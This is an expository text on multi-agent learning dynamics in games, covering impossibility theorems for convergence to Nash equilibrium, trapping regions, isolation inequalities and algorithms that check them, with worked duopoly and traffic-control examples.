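Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem does not apply to a rule that uses every player's rewards. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) asked in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* whether even such a rule could converge in every game, and found that the shape of the set of equilibria can be an obstacle.

The example is a two-player game with three actions per player, a variant of rock–paper–scissors due to Kohlberg and Mertens. Each player's three probabilities add up to one, so any two of them determine the policy, and the space of joint policies has four dimensions. The Nash equilibria in this space form a closed loop of six straight segments.

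*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023), the published version of the work, defines convergence through a Lyapunov function V. Every Nash equilibrium must be a fixed point of the learning rule, and V must decrease along every trajectory outside the equilibria and be constant on each connected set of equilibria. The paper proves that no continuous, deterministic rule meets these conditions in the Kohlberg–Mertens game, in either continuous or discrete time, whatever information about the game the rule uses.

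The reason is topological. The space of joint policies has no hole in it, so a surface can be stretched across the loop of equilibria like a soap film. If every point of the film moves according to a learning rule that converges in the required sense, the whole film eventually ends up inside a thin tube around the loop. Its edge stays fixed because it consists of equilibria, and the film cannot tear because the rule is continuous. The film must therefore still span the loop, which is impossible inside a thin tube, so no such rule exists.

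Milionis and colleagues make this precise with the Conley index, an algebraic description of the holes in a trapping region around an attractor. A trapping region is a closed set that the learning rule carries into its own interior. All trapping regions around the same attractor must have the same index. Here the entire policy space and the thin tube would both have to be such regions, but only the tube has a hole, so their indices differ.

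According to the 2022 preprint, the result shows that, in some games, any learning rule has starting points from which learning does not end up at a Nash equilibrium. This is too strong if "end up" has its ordinary meaning. The published paper discusses a disc on which every point moves straight up, slowing to zero speed at the rim. Every trajectory reaches a resting point on the rim, so if the rim were the loop of equilibria, learning would converge from every start. But a small push off the bottom of the rim sends the learner all the way to the top, and small pushes along the rim can then return it to the bottom, where the upward movement can begin again. No function V can fall along the upward path and have the same value at both ends. The theorem rules out convergence in which the whole loop is stable, but every trajectory may still reach an equilibrium.

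The example also depends on the game being degenerate, with a continuum of equilibria. Almost any small change to the payoffs would leave an odd number of separate equilibria instead. For every nondegenerate game, Milionis and colleagues give a rule that converges. The players move straight toward an equilibrium chosen in advance, at a speed proportional to how much they could still gain by changing their policies individually. The speed is zero at the other equilibria, so they are also fixed points.

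They also prove a version for approximate equilibria, where no player can gain more than ε by changing its policy alone. This version holds for a non-negligible set of games, so a small change in the payoffs no longer destroys the result. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the preprint's calculations allow ε up to about 0.09. However, this version also assumes that the rule stops at every approximate equilibrium, so it does not apply to a rule that passes through some of them on its way to an exact equilibrium.

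### Convergent rules that may be too hard to compute

A rule that heads straight for a chosen equilibrium hardly counts as learning, since someone has to find the equilibrium first. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, therefore ask whether a convergent rule can be locally tractable, meaning that the agents can compute each step in polynomial time. The work per step then grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the game, though the number of steps may still be very large.

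Convergence has several definitions. The weakest requires every trajectory to approach some Nash equilibrium. A stronger one also requires a Lyapunov function. The strongest also requires this function to have the same value throughout each connected set of equilibria, and the theorem of Milionis and colleagues concerns only this definition. The straight-line rule meets the two weaker definitions in every game, degenerate or not.

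Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class PPAD. Computer scientists generally doubt that such a method exists, which would mean that P = PPAD. Biggar and colleagues show that a locally tractable straight-line rule would provide one, because a single step of the rule gives a line through the chosen equilibrium, and they have an efficient way to find any equilibrium on a given line.

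Another, less obvious rule cuts the policy space into slices, each with its own equilibrium. In each slice the agents move roughly towards that equilibrium, with adjustments that keep the motion continuous from one slice to the next. If this rule were locally tractable, one could test whether a game has only one equilibrium by taking a step from a random joint policy and extending it into a line. The line always passes through the equilibrium if there is only one, and almost surely misses them all if there are several. Since deciding whether a game has a single equilibrium is NP-hard, fast randomised algorithms would then exist for every problem in NP, which is also considered unlikely.

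The most general result covers learning rules that have a Lyapunov function, a score that improves at each step. If the rule and the function could both be computed efficiently for all games, finding a Nash equilibrium would be a local search problem. The complexity class PPAD would then equal a smaller class, CLS, but most researchers believe the two differ. So even if some efficient rule converges in every game, it probably has no Lyapunov function that can be computed efficiently.

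The broader claim, which doesn't assume a Lyapunov function, is that a locally tractable rule that converges to Nash equilibrium in every game would imply P = PPAD. This is still a conjecture, and Biggar and colleagues explain why it may be difficult to prove. The usual kind of proof would treat the learning rule as a black box, query its steps at a modest number of joint policies, and compute an equilibrium from the results. They show that a convergent rule could return a tiny step for every query, in a direction that could have been computed without the rule, so the results would be useless for finding an equilibrium unless P = PPAD. This is an obstacle to one style of proof, not evidence that the conjecture is false.

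### A game with no good place to stop

All the games so far have a Nash equilibrium, and the difficulty is in reaching it. Letcher instead constructed a game in which each agent's loss is well behaved but there is nowhere satisfactory to stop. Two agents control the numbers x and y and have the losses

L₁ = x⁶/6 − x²/2 + xy + q and L₂ = y⁶/6 − y²/2 − xy − q,

where q = ¼(y⁴/(1 + x²) − x⁴/(1 + y²)).

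Both losses grow without bound as the joint policy moves away from the origin in any direction, a property called coercivity. A single coercive loss always has a global minimum, but in this game the only point where both agents' gradients are zero is the origin, which is a strict maximum. Near it, the terms −x²/2 and −y²/2 mean that each agent lowers its loss by moving either way. The terms xy and −xy push the agents around the origin in a way that prevents any other critical point, and the higher powers make both losses large far from the origin.

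An algorithm for this game can have only four outcomes. The joint policy may diverge to infinity, where both losses are infinite. It may converge to the origin, which is the worst point nearby for both agents. It may converge to some other point, where at least one agent could improve by following its gradient. Or it may stay bounded and never converge. Letcher calls an algorithm reasonable if it converges only to critical points and almost never to a strict maximum. In this game, a reasonable algorithm must either diverge or stay bounded without converging, and he suggests that cycling may be less bad than diverging.

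This result covers far more algorithms than Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem, because the agents may share information, remember earlier rounds or act at random. Their target is also easier to reach, since a critical point need not be a Nash equilibrium. The obstacle therefore comes entirely from the game, rather than from limits on the agents' information, memory or use of randomness.

This game is also why searching for a better Lyapunov function would not help. Suppose an algorithm stays bounded and some continuous quantity, bounded below, falls at every step until the algorithm stops. The joint policy's only limit points would then be points where the algorithm stops. A reasonable algorithm stops only at the origin, but it almost always avoids the origin, so no such quantity exists for this game.

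Letcher's second theorem shows that learning is not always safe even when a good resting place exists. He replaces the maximum with a strict minimum by changing the game only inside a tiny circle around the origin. The minimum attracts gradient learners that start close enough, but outside the circle the losses are the same as before, up to a constant. For any reasonable algorithm, any bounded and continuous distribution of starting points and any probability below one, he can make the circle small enough that the algorithm cycles or diverges with at least that probability. He picks the game after the algorithm and the starting distribution are fixed, so a designer who knew where the minimum was could still start the agents inside the circle.

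His third theorem concerns the game mentioned earlier, in which many gradient methods almost surely stay bounded without converging if their steps are small enough. It is a zero-sum game with losses

L₁ = xy − x²/2 + y²/2 + x⁴/4 − y⁴/4 and L₂ = −L₁.

The origin is again the only critical point and a strict maximum. Under continuous-time gradient learning, the distance from the origin grows when it is below 1 and shrinks when it is above √2. The agents therefore end up circling in the ring between these distances, which contains no rest point, so they stay bounded but do not converge.

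The theorem covers plain gradient descent and several methods designed to improve on it, including alternating descent and the correction built from the antisymmetric matrix A. It also covers extragradient, which takes a trial step and then uses the gradient found there, and LOLA, in which each agent accounts for how its own move will affect the other's learning. With large steps, the methods may instead diverge or converge to the maximum. In the earlier game with coercive losses, the methods cycled in all 1,000 runs from random starting points with a step size of 0.01.

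### How common the bad games are

A single counterexample game is enough to prove an impossibility theorem. Letcher leaves open whether cycling arises in high-dimensional games of practical interest, such as generative adversarial networks or multi-agent reinforcement learning. His constructions do not show that such systems must cycle, and minima with large regions of attraction may prevent it.

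*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) counts how often one simple rule works in games with finitely many actions. In each round, every player switches to its best reply to the others' last actions with some fixed probability, and otherwise repeats its previous action. The rule is uncoupled and needs no memory beyond the last round. Without the chance of repeating an action, two players who want to match but start on different actions would swap actions every round and never match.

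To analyse this rule, Johnston and colleagues draw a graph with one dot for each combination of actions and an arrow wherever one player can do strictly better by switching to a best reply. A pure Nash equilibrium is a dot with no outgoing arrows. They call a game connected if it has at least one pure equilibrium and every other dot has a path of arrows to each pure equilibrium. In a connected game the players almost surely reach a pure equilibrium, because from any combination they have some chance of following such a path to its end.

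The theorem concerns generic games, in which no player is indifferent between two of its actions when the others' actions are fixed. Among generic games that have a pure Nash equilibrium, the share that are not connected is at most e^(−cn), where n is the number of players and c is a positive constant. This bound requires that the number of actions per player be at most a constant times √(n/log n). With a fixed number of actions, such games that are not connected therefore become exponentially rare as players are added.

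Potential games are vanishingly rare among the games counted, so they do not explain this result. Most of the connected games contain cycles, but players eventually leave them because the timing of their moves is random. The result is also compatible with Hart and Mas-Colell's finding that no rule this simple reaches a pure equilibrium in every generic game that has one. The exceptional games exist for any number of players above two, but they make up a small share when there are many players with few actions.

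The study by Sanders, Farmer and Galla seems to find the opposite, since convergence became rarer as they added players to random games. But their players had very many actions and gradually shifted probabilities between them instead of switching straight to best replies. Johnston and colleagues also count only games with a pure equilibrium. Randomly drawn generic games have one pure equilibrium on average, but some have several and others, like matching pennies and Jordan's game, have none.

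The four traffic controllers fall outside the theorem's main case because they are few and each has dozens of possible splits. Johnston and colleagues report that when the number of players is fixed and the number of actions grows, the share of connected games tends to a limit below one. Their analysis also gives no bound on how long convergence takes, so even in a connected game the controllers might spend a long time on poor settings before reaching an equilibrium.

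## What a trapping region is and what it proves

Suppose a road authority wants both streets at each of four junctions to get at least 20 seconds of green in every 60-second cycle. Each controller's number must then stay between 20 and 40, so the permitted joint policies form a four-dimensional box, [20, 40]⁴. The authority needs to know that no update can take the joint policy out of this box.

### The definition

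A trapping region is a compact set T of joint policies for which

x + γF(x) ∈ int T for every x in T.

In a space with N coordinates, a set is compact if it is bounded and includes its boundary. The interior, int T, is T without its boundary. For the box, the interior consists of the joint policies in which every green time is strictly between 20 and 40 seconds. A single update must therefore take every joint policy in T, including those on the boundary, into the interior. The step size is part of the definition because a set may trap learning with small steps but not with large ones.

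Mathematicians use trapping regions to find where a system ends up without solving its equations. *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001), a chapter of lecture notes, presents them as a standard way to locate attracting sets. Czechowski and Oliehoek kept the classical definition and, to their knowledge, were the first to apply it directly to learning and control.

A set is forward invariant if no update takes a joint policy out of it. *Detecting invariant expanding cones for generating word sets to identify chaos* (2020) defines both forward invariance and trapping regions. Forward invariance is the weaker condition because it allows points to land on the boundary. In the xy game, learners that take alternating steps stay on an ellipse. The filled ellipse is forward invariant but not a trapping region, because points on its edge stay on the edge. No other shape would be a trapping region either,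 since alternating steps preserve area and an update that mapped a region into its own interior would reduce its area.

The stricter condition leaves some room for error. The updated copy of T lies at a positive distance from the boundary of T, so an update that is wrong by less than this distance still lands inside T. *Attraction and Repulsion* states as a lemma that a trapping region for one map is also a trapping region for every map close enough to it. The ellipse has no such margin, so a tiny outward error in every round would eventually take the alternating learners out of it.

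### Containment and an equilibrium

Czechowski and Oliehoek's first theorem has two parts. The first is that a learning trajectory that starts in T never leaves it. If the joint policy is in T now, the next one is in int T, which is part of T, so the one after that is also in int T, and so on. This holds whether the trajectory converges, cycles or moves chaotically.

The second part is that if T is also convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points, then int T contains a learning equilibrium. The proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem: every continuous map from a non-empty, compact, convex set into itself maps at least one point to itself. In one dimension, for example, if a continuous function g maps the interval from 20 to 40 into itself, then g(x) − x is at least zero at 20 and at most zero at 40, so it must be zero somewhere in that interval.

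The learning update is continuous if F is, and it maps T into itself. Some point x\* in T therefore satisfies

x\* = x\* + γF(x\*)

and since γ is positive, F(x\*) = 0. The update takes every point of T into the interior, so x\* is in the interior too.

If T is not convex, it may contain no equilibrium. In Letcher's zero-sum game from the previous section, learners end up circling the only critical point, the origin, at distances between 1 and √2. The slightly wider ring from 0.9 to 1.5 is a trapping region for small enough steps, but the origin lies in its hole.

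The square [−1.5, 1.5]² is a convex trapping region in this game for small steps. The equilibrium inside it is the origin, which is the worst nearby choice for each agent and repels learners that start close to it. So the theorem doesn't show that the equilibrium in a trapping region is good, that it is a Nash equilibrium, or that learning ever approaches it.

A trapping region may also contain several equilibria. *Attraction and Repulsion* discusses the map x → x²(3 − 2x), the update of a single learner with F(x) = x(2x − 1)(1 − x) and γ = 1. The interval [−0.2, 1.2] is a trapping region with equilibria at 0, ½ and 1. A learner in this interval approaches 0 if it starts below ½ and approaches 1 if it starts above ½. If 0 were a disastrous policy and 1 an excellent one, containment in this interval would be of little use.

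Repeated updates turn T into a sequence of sets, each inside the one before. The points that belong to all of them form the attracting set, which every trajectory from T approaches. In the example, almost every trajectory ends at 0 or 1, but the attracting set is the whole interval [0, 1]. This is because the attracting set of a connected region is connected, so it includes everything between the two resting points. In other systems, the attracting set can be a fractal, and its dynamics can be very hard to determine even when the trapping region is a simple shape.

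### From the whole region to its boundary

Czechowski and Oliehoek show that, if the steps are small enough, it is sufficient to test the definition on the boundary of T instead of at every joint policy in T. If F points inward everywhere on the boundary, then because F is continuous, it also points inward in a thin layer just inside the boundary. The speed of learning has a maximum on the compact set T, so a small enough γ makes every step shorter than the layer is thick. A joint policy would therefore have to enter the layer before it could leave T, and from there the next update takes it back towards the interior.

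If the steps are too large, learners can jump across the layer. For example, a single learner with F(x) = 10x − 11x³ on the interval [−1, 1] has direction −1 at the right end and +1 at the left end, so the direction points inward at both. With γ = 0.5, a learner at 1 moves safely to 0.5, and a learner at −1 moves safely to −0.5. But a learner at 0.5 jumps to about 2.3, which is outside the interval.

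Checking only the boundary reduces the dimension of the problem by one. The box for the four traffic controllers has eight three-dimensional faces. A grid with 100 values per coordinate has 100 million points in the box and about 8 million on its faces.

### The isolation inequalities

For a box, in which each coordinate x_k lies between a lower limit a_k and an upper limit b_k, pointing inward means that for every k

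F_k(x) > 0 at every x in T with x_k = a_k, and

F_k(x) < 0 at every x in T with x_k = b_k.

Czechowski and Oliehoek call these the isolation inequalities. In the traffic example, a controller at 20 seconds must respond to its queues by lengthening the north–south green, and a controller at 40 seconds must shorten it. Both conditions must hold for every combination of splits between 20 and 40 that the other three controllers might use. For a region with a smooth curved boundary, F must instead have a negative dot product with the outward normal vector at every boundary point.

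Their second theorem gives an explicit limit on the step size. Let m be the margin, which is the smallest inward speed of learning on any face. Let M be the largest absolute value that any component of F takes in T, and let L be a Lipschitz constant of F, so that F changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the isolation inequalities hold, T is a trapping region for every step size

γ < m / (LM).

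To see why, consider a point at distance d from the lower face of coordinate k. On the face itself F_k is at least m, so at this point it is at least m − Ld. It can therefore be negative only if d is at least m/L. A downward step from such a point covers at most γM, which is less than m/L, so it falls short of the face. If F_k is zero or positive, the coordinate does not fall at all. The same reasoning with the signs reversed covers the upper faces. (One line of the printed proof has a maximum where the argument requires a minimum, but the theorem itself is correct.)

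The estimate F_k ≥ m − Ld also gives a larger limit on the step size, which Czechowski and Oliehoek do not state. A point at distance d moves towards the face by at most γ(Ld − m). If γ is no greater than 1/L, this is less than d, so the point cannot reach the face. The isolation inequalities are therefore sufficient for every step size up to 1/L, however small the margin. This limit is at least m/(LM), because m cannot exceed M. The margin still determines how large an error in F the inequalities can tolerate.

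### Two firms that stay in business

Czechowski and Oliehoek apply the method to a Cournot duopoly, an economic model from 1838 in which two firms each decide how much to produce. Firm 1 produces x₁ and sells it at the price 1 − x₁ − 0.2x₂. Firm 2 produces x₂ and sells it at 1 − x₂ − 0.1x₁. Each firm's price falls quickly with its own output and slowly with its rival's, because the two goods are only partial substitutes. Production costs 0.5 per unit, so firm 1's profit is

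x₁(1 − x₁ − 0.2x₂) − 0.5x₁

and each firm adjusts its output along the gradient of its own profit. Differentiating gives the learning operator:

F₁ = 0.5 − 2x₁ − 0.2x₂ and F₂ = 0.5 − 2x₂ − 0.1x₁.

The candidate region is T = [0.15, 0.3] × [0.1, 0.3]. On each of its four faces, one output is fixed and the other can take any value in its interval.

| Face | Learning direction on the face | Smallest inward speed |
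|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0.15 | F₁ = 0.2 − 0.2x₂ | 0.14, at x₂ = 0.3 |
| x₁ = 0.3 | F₁ = −0.1 − 0.2x₂ | 0.12, at x₂ = 0.1 |
| x₂ = 0.1 | F₂ = 0.3 − 0.1x₁ | 0.27, at x₁ = 0.3 |
| x₂ = 0.3 | F₂ = −0.1 − 0.1x₁ | 0.115, at x₁ = 0.15 |

F₁ is positive on the first face and negative on the second, and F₂ is positive on the third and negative on the fourth, so all the isolation inequalities hold, with a margin of 0.115. For small enough steps, firm 1's output never falls below 0.15 and firm 2's never falls below 0.1, so neither firm stops producing. Both outputs also stay at or below 0.3, which keeps firm 1's price at or above 0.64 and firm 2's at or above 0.67, so neither firm ever sells below its cost of 0.5.

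Since T is convex, there must be a learning equilibrium inside it. Solving F₁ = F₂ = 0 puts it at about (0.226, 0.239). We cannot tell from the signs on the faces whether the firms converge to it.

A box can also contain the equilibrium without trapping learning. If we lower firm 1's upper limit from 0.3 to 0.23, the equilibrium is still inside the box. But F₁ is 0.02 at the corner (0.23, 0.1), so firm 1 exceeds its limit in the next round.

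For the step size, Czechowski and Oliehoek use L = 4.3, the sum of the absolute values of the four rates of change in F. The largest component of F in T is 0.285, which is firm 2's speed at the corner (0.15, 0.1). Their formula gives 0.115 / (4.3 × 0.285), or about 0.09. They report a more cautious limit of 0.0025. The limit 1/L is about 0.23.

The true threshold is higher still. *Steplength Thresholds for Invariance Preserving of Discretization Methods of Dynamical Systems* (2014) shows how to find the largest safe step for a linear system on a region with flat faces by solving a finite number of linear optimisation problems. In the duopoly we can do this by hand, because F is linear apart from a constant and the most extreme updates start from the corners. All four corners stay inside until γ reaches about 0.70, which is about 280 times the reported limit. At that step size, firm 2's output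 jumps from 0.1 all the way to 0.3 in one round. A step size above one of the calculated limits is therefore not evidence that learning will leave the region.

### What a box adds for independent learners

Czechowski and Oliehoek check box-shaped regions because the inequalities are simple. Boxes also have advantages for agents that do not coordinate. The paper does not discuss these advantages, but they follow from the inequalities and the 1/L argument above.

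Each agent's inequalities depend on the other agents only through their intervals, so each agent can check its own. Firm 1 must check that F₁ is positive at an output of 0.15 and negative at 0.3, for every x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. It can do this without knowing firm 2's costs, profits or learning method. If firm 2 confirms its own two inequalities, the box traps both firms. Each firm guarantees to stay within its interval as long as the other does. This isn't circular, because both start inside the box and each update depends only on where they were in the previous round.

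If one agent's learning rule changes but its interval stays the same, only that agent needs a new check. Even if its interval widens, the other agents' checks may still hold. Firm 1's inequalities, for example, hold for every x₂ in [0, 1), so firm 1 would stay between 0.15 and 0.3 even if firm 2 stopped learning and chose its outputs at random from [0, 1).

The agents can also use different step sizes, since the signs of F on the faces don't depend on γ. In the 1/L argument, we compare a point with the nearest point on a face, which differs from it only in coordinate k. The constant that matters for that coordinate is therefore the rate at which F_k changes with x_k alone. For both firms this rate is 2, so each can choose any step size up to 0.5 without consulting the other.

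The agents also do not have to update at the same time. If only some of them update in a given round, their new values lie inside their intervals and the other values do not change, so the joint policy stays in the box. An agent can even react to outdated information about the others, because their old values were also within their intervals.

Other shapes lack these properties. In the earlier game with costs f₁ and f₂, F(x) = (−2x₁ − 2x₂, 2x₁ + x₂). If the agents share a step size below 0.5, suitably shaped filled ellipses around the origin are trapping regions. But if agent 2's step size is more than twice agent 1's, the learners spiral outward and leave every such ellipse, however small the steps are.

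No box is a trapping region in this game. A box is convex, so a trapping box would have to contain the only equilibrium, (0, 0), in its interior. Its upper face for agent 2 would then include a point (0, b) with b positive, where F₂ equals b and points outward. Agent 2 returns towards zero only because agent 1 responds to it, but in a trapping box every agent must turn back at its own limits whatever the others do within theirs.

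Computer scientists use the same property of boxes to prove convergence when many machines share a calculation and update at irregular times. The standard theorem, which *Semilinear Dynamic Programming* (2025) traces to 1983, uses a sequence of nested boxes that shrinks to a single point, with each update taking one box into the next. According to *Dynamic Asynchronous Iterations* (2020), the result holds despite irregular timing because each box splits into a separate set for each machine. One box is enough to prove containment, but the proof of convergence needs the shrinking sequence.

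### Barrier functions and Lyapunov functions

Control engineers use the terms "safety" and "liveness" to distinguish containment from convergence. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces this vocabulary to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who introduced safety in 1977 in work on the correctness of programs. A safety property, such as staying in a set, means that bad things never happen, while a liveness property, such as reaching a stable equilibrium, means that good things eventually happen.

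The isolation inequalities are closely related to a theorem that Mitio Nagumo proved in the 1940s for continuous motion ẋ = F(x). Suppose the safe set consists of the points where a smooth function h is at least zero, and the gradient of h does not vanish on the boundary. The set is forward invariant if and only if h is not decreasing along the motion at any boundary point. *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) gives a more general version that also covers sets with corners. It requires F to lie in the tangent cone at every boundary point, which for a convex set means F does not point out of the set. For a box, this gives F_k ≥ 0 on the lower faces and F_k ≤ 0 on the upper ones. The isolation inequalities are the strict versions of these conditions.

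Learners that update in discrete steps may need the strict signs. In continuous time, the circle in the xy game meets Nagumo's condition because the motion runs along it, yet every simultaneous step from the circle lands outside the disc it encloses. Horváth, Song and Terlaky (2016), in *Invariance Preserving Discretization Methods of Dynamical Systems*, describe the same problem for ellipsoids, where straight steps leave the set, however short they are, if a trajectory runs along the boundary. They also prove that a single step limit works for an entire compact set if each point has its own limit, below which a step moves it into the interior, and the update does not magnify small differences between points without bound.

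A control barrier function extends Nagumo's condition from the boundary to the whole safe set. It requires h to fall no faster than α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The system can approach the boundary, but the limit on its approach speed tightens as it gets closer. An engineer can then compute the smallest change to an existing controller's commands that satisfies this condition. Applying this method to independent learners would require someone to override their updates, or each learner to modify its own. Checking a trapping region leaves the learners as they are and only establishes whether they will stay inside it. Czechowski and Oliehoek suggest that a road authority could use such a check to approve the algorithms of automated road users before deployment.

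A Lyapunov function V, in the sense used so far, proves convergence as well as containment. A trajectory that starts where V is at most c can never reach a point where V is greater than c. This holds for every c, so learning can never return to a higher level of V once it has dropped to a lower one. Ames and colleagues consider this requirement unnecessarily strong when the only aim is to stay in one safe set. Traffic controllers that wander around their box forever would violate it. A Lyapunov function must also decrease throughout the region, whereas the isolation inequalities apply only to the boundary.

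Czechowski and Oliehoek state that Lyapunov methods apply only where learning converges locally, because a Lyapunov function implies an attracting equilibrium. This is correct for functions that fall until learning stops, but mathematicians also use the term for any continuous function that never rises along a trajectory. Bernardi, Sensi and Wiseman (2026), in *Recurrent sets and Lyapunov functions*, survey results that began with Charles Conley's theorem that every continuous flow on a compact space has a function of this broader kind. The function falls everywhere except at recurrent points, which are points that a trajectory can leave and return to if we allow arbitrarily small jumps along the way. When learners wind towards a limit cycle, for example, such a function falls as they approach the cycle and is constant along it.

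Franks (2017), in *Notes on Chain Recurrence and Lyapunonv Functions*, proves the corresponding result for motion in discrete steps, provided each step is reversible. The proof uses an attractor and its repeller, the set that attracts trajectories when time runs backwards. For each point, Franks compares the distances to the attractor and to the repeller as a ratio and takes the largest value of that ratio over the point's entire future. The function is a weighted average of these largest values along the trajectory. To compute it this way, a designer would already have to know where learning goes.

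The proof also starts from something very close to a trapping region, a neighbourhood whose closure maps into the neighbourhood itself. Franks defines an attractor as the set that remains after repeatedly updating such a neighbourhood. Finding such a neighbourhood therefore proves that it contains an attractor, but doesn't show whether the attractor is a point, a loop or something more complicated.

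## Checking whether a candidate region traps learning

For the two firms, we could check the whole boundary by hand, because F is a simple formula and each face is a line segment. With most learners, we have no formula that covers the infinitely many joint policies on a face, and a computer can evaluate F at only finitely many of them. Correct signs at those points prove the isolation inequalities only if we also have a bound on how much F can change between the points.

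Czechowski and Oliehoek give two algorithms for checking a box. Algorithm 1 requires a known Lipschitz constant, and any box it accepts is a trapping region for small enough steps. Algorithm 2 only samples F, for instance by running a simulator, so its acceptance is usually evidence rather than proof.

### Algorithm 1: halving the faces

Algorithm 1 takes the learning operator F, a box T and an upper bound L on the Lipschitz constant of F over T. It handles each of the 2N faces separately. On a face of coordinate k, only the component F_k matters, and its inward speed is how fast it moves the joint policy away from that face and into the box. The steps are:

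1. Take a piece of the face, starting with the whole face, and evaluate F_k at its centre.
2. If F_k is zero or points outward there, stop and reject T.
3. If the inward speed is greater than L × diameter / 2, accept the piece. The diameter is the distance between opposite corners.
4. Otherwise, cut the piece in half across its longest side and repeat the steps for both halves.

The algorithm accepts T when it has accepted every piece of every face.

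In the duopoly, T is [0.15, 0.3] × [0.1, 0.3] and L is 4.3. On the face x₁ = 0.15, where x₂ runs from 0.1 to 0.3, the inward speed is 0.2 − 0.2x₂. At the centre, x₂ = 0.2, it is 0.16. The algorithm accepts the face only if this speed exceeds 4.3 × 0.2 / 2 = 0.43, so it cuts the face at x₂ = 0.2. The threshold for each half is 0.215, but the speed at the centre of each is still below that, so the algorithm cuts both halves again.

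| Length of each piece | Inward speeds at the centres | Speed needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.43 | halve |
| 0.1 | 0.17, 0.15 | 0.215 | halve both |
| 0.05 | 0.175, 0.165, 0.155, 0.145 | 0.1075 | accept all four |

Accepting a piece proves that the isolation inequality holds throughout it. No point in the piece is farther from the centre than half the diameter, so F_k can differ from its value at the centre by at most L × diameter / 2. If the inward speed at the centre is greater than this, F_k cannot reach zero anywhere in the piece. The accepted pieces together cover the face, so the inequality holds on all of it.

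Rejection is also a proof. If F_k is zero or points outward at some point of a face, a learner there lands on the boundary or outside T, whatever the step size. For example, if we lower firm 1's upper limit to 0.23, F₁ is exactly zero at the centre of that face, (0.23, 0.2), and the algorithm rejects the box after one evaluation there. (Computers round numbers, so a fully rigorous run also has to bound the rounding errors.)

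The original box takes 24 evaluations over its four faces, most of them needed only because L is larger than necessary. L = 4.3 includes the rate at which each firm's direction changes with its own output, but that output is fixed on the face being checked. Along the face x₁ = 0.15, F₁ changes at a rate of 0.2 per unit of x₂. With this rate in place of L, the speed needed at the centre is 0.02, and the algorithm accepts the face after one evaluation. The same is true of the other three faces, so four evaluations are enough.

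A cautious L also gives a cautious estimate of the margin. On an accepted piece, the algorithm guarantees that the inward speed is at least its value at the centre minus L × diameter / 2. In the duopoly, the lowest guarantee is 0.0175, while the true margin is 0.115. In another example, Czechowski and Oliehoek calculated their step-size limits from quantities that the algorithm produced. If they did the same for the duopoly, that would partly explain why they report a limit of 0.0025 when their formula gives about 0.09.

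### When the loop never ends

Theorem 3 guarantees that Algorithm 1 stops if T is a trapping region. In that case the inward speed has a positive minimum over the faces, so every piece passes once it is small enough. If F_k points outward somewhere on a face, it also points outward in a small area around that point. Repeated halving eventually puts the centre of a piece in this area, and the algorithm then rejects T.

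But F_k may also touch zero without changing sign, so that learning runs tangent to the face. Suppose a face has one coordinate y, running from 0 to 1, and the inward speed is (y − ⅓)², which is zero only at y = ⅓. The algorithm never evaluates F_k at ⅓, because the centres are at ½, ¼, ¾, ⅛ and other fractions whose denominators are powers of two. It cannot reject the piece that contains ⅓, because the speed at the centre is positive. It cannot accept the piece either, because if the piece has length d, the speed at its centre is at most d²/4, which is less than the required Ld/2. The algorithm therefore keeps halving forever.

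A box with a tangency is not a trapping region, because a learner at the tangent point doesn't move into the interior. Learning may still stay inside the box forever, because the 1/L argument also works when the margin is zero, so the box is forward invariant for step sizes up to 1/L. A check that never finishes is therefore not a sign that learning will escape. In practice, a programmer would set a minimum piece size, return "undecided" on reaching it, and try a slightly different box.

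### How many pieces Algorithm 1 needs

Theorem 3 also includes a bound on the cost. For a box with sides of length 1 and margin m, Czechowski and Oliehoek state that the number of operations is at most of the order of

N × (log(L/2m))^(N−1).

This bound is too low. The proof counts about log(L/2m) halvings along each of the N − 1 dimensions of a face and multiplies these counts, but k halvings divide a dimension into 2^k parts, not k. Each dimension therefore contributes a factor of about L/2m, and a face may need on the order of (L/2m)^(N−1) pieces, or somewhat more because the diagonal of a piece is longer than its sides.

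For example, suppose that N = 3, so each face is a square, that L = 1, and that the inward speed is 0.01 everywhere on one face. The algorithm cannot accept any piece until its diameter is below 0.02, which takes 13 rounds of halving and produces 8,192 pieces. The stated bound uses the square of log₂(50), which is about 32. A bound of this type ignores constant factors, so the gap between 32 and 8,192 is not by itself a contradiction. But the two numbers also grow at different rates. Halving the inward speed to 0.005 quadruples the number of pieces to 32,768, while the stated bound rises by only about 40 per cent.

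If the inward speed is low only near one point and rises steadily away from it, the algorithm needs small pieces only near that point. The number of pieces then grows much more slowly as the margin shrinks, but it still grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. Czechowski and Oliehoek acknowledge this exponential growth and describe high-dimensional settings as a challenge for future research. Their examples for Algorithm 1 have two agents with one parameter each. They report a run time for one of these examples, which took at most a few seconds to check on a laptop.

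### Algorithm 2: sampling the faces

Traffic controllers have no formula for how a queue depends on the four green times. A designer can only simulate the traffic with particular settings and see which way each controller would adjust them. Algorithm 2 evaluates F_k in this way at M evenly spaced points on each face. It rejects T if F_k is zero or points outward at any of these points, and otherwise accepts it. It makes 2NM evaluations in total, so it always stops.

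A rejection is as conclusive as in Algorithm 1 if the sampled values are accurate. An acceptance does not rule out outward movement between the samples. For example, suppose a single coordinate y varies from 20 to 40 along a face, the inward speed is 1 + 2cos(2πy/5), and the samples are at 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40. The speed is 3 at every sample but −1 halfway between neighbouring samples, so learning leaves the box there.

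Theorem 4 gives a condition under which the samples do prove that T is a trapping region. Let m\* be the smallest inward speed at any sample, and let D be the mesh size, the greatest distance from any point on a face to the nearest sample on that face. If

L < m\*/D

then T is a trapping region for the step sizes allowed by the margin formula. The reason is the same as for Algorithm 1: between a sample and the points nearest to it, F_k changes by at most LD, which is too little to reverse its sign. In the cosine example, m\*/D is 3/2.5 = 1.2, but L is about 2.5, so the theorem does not apply.

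### The traffic experiment

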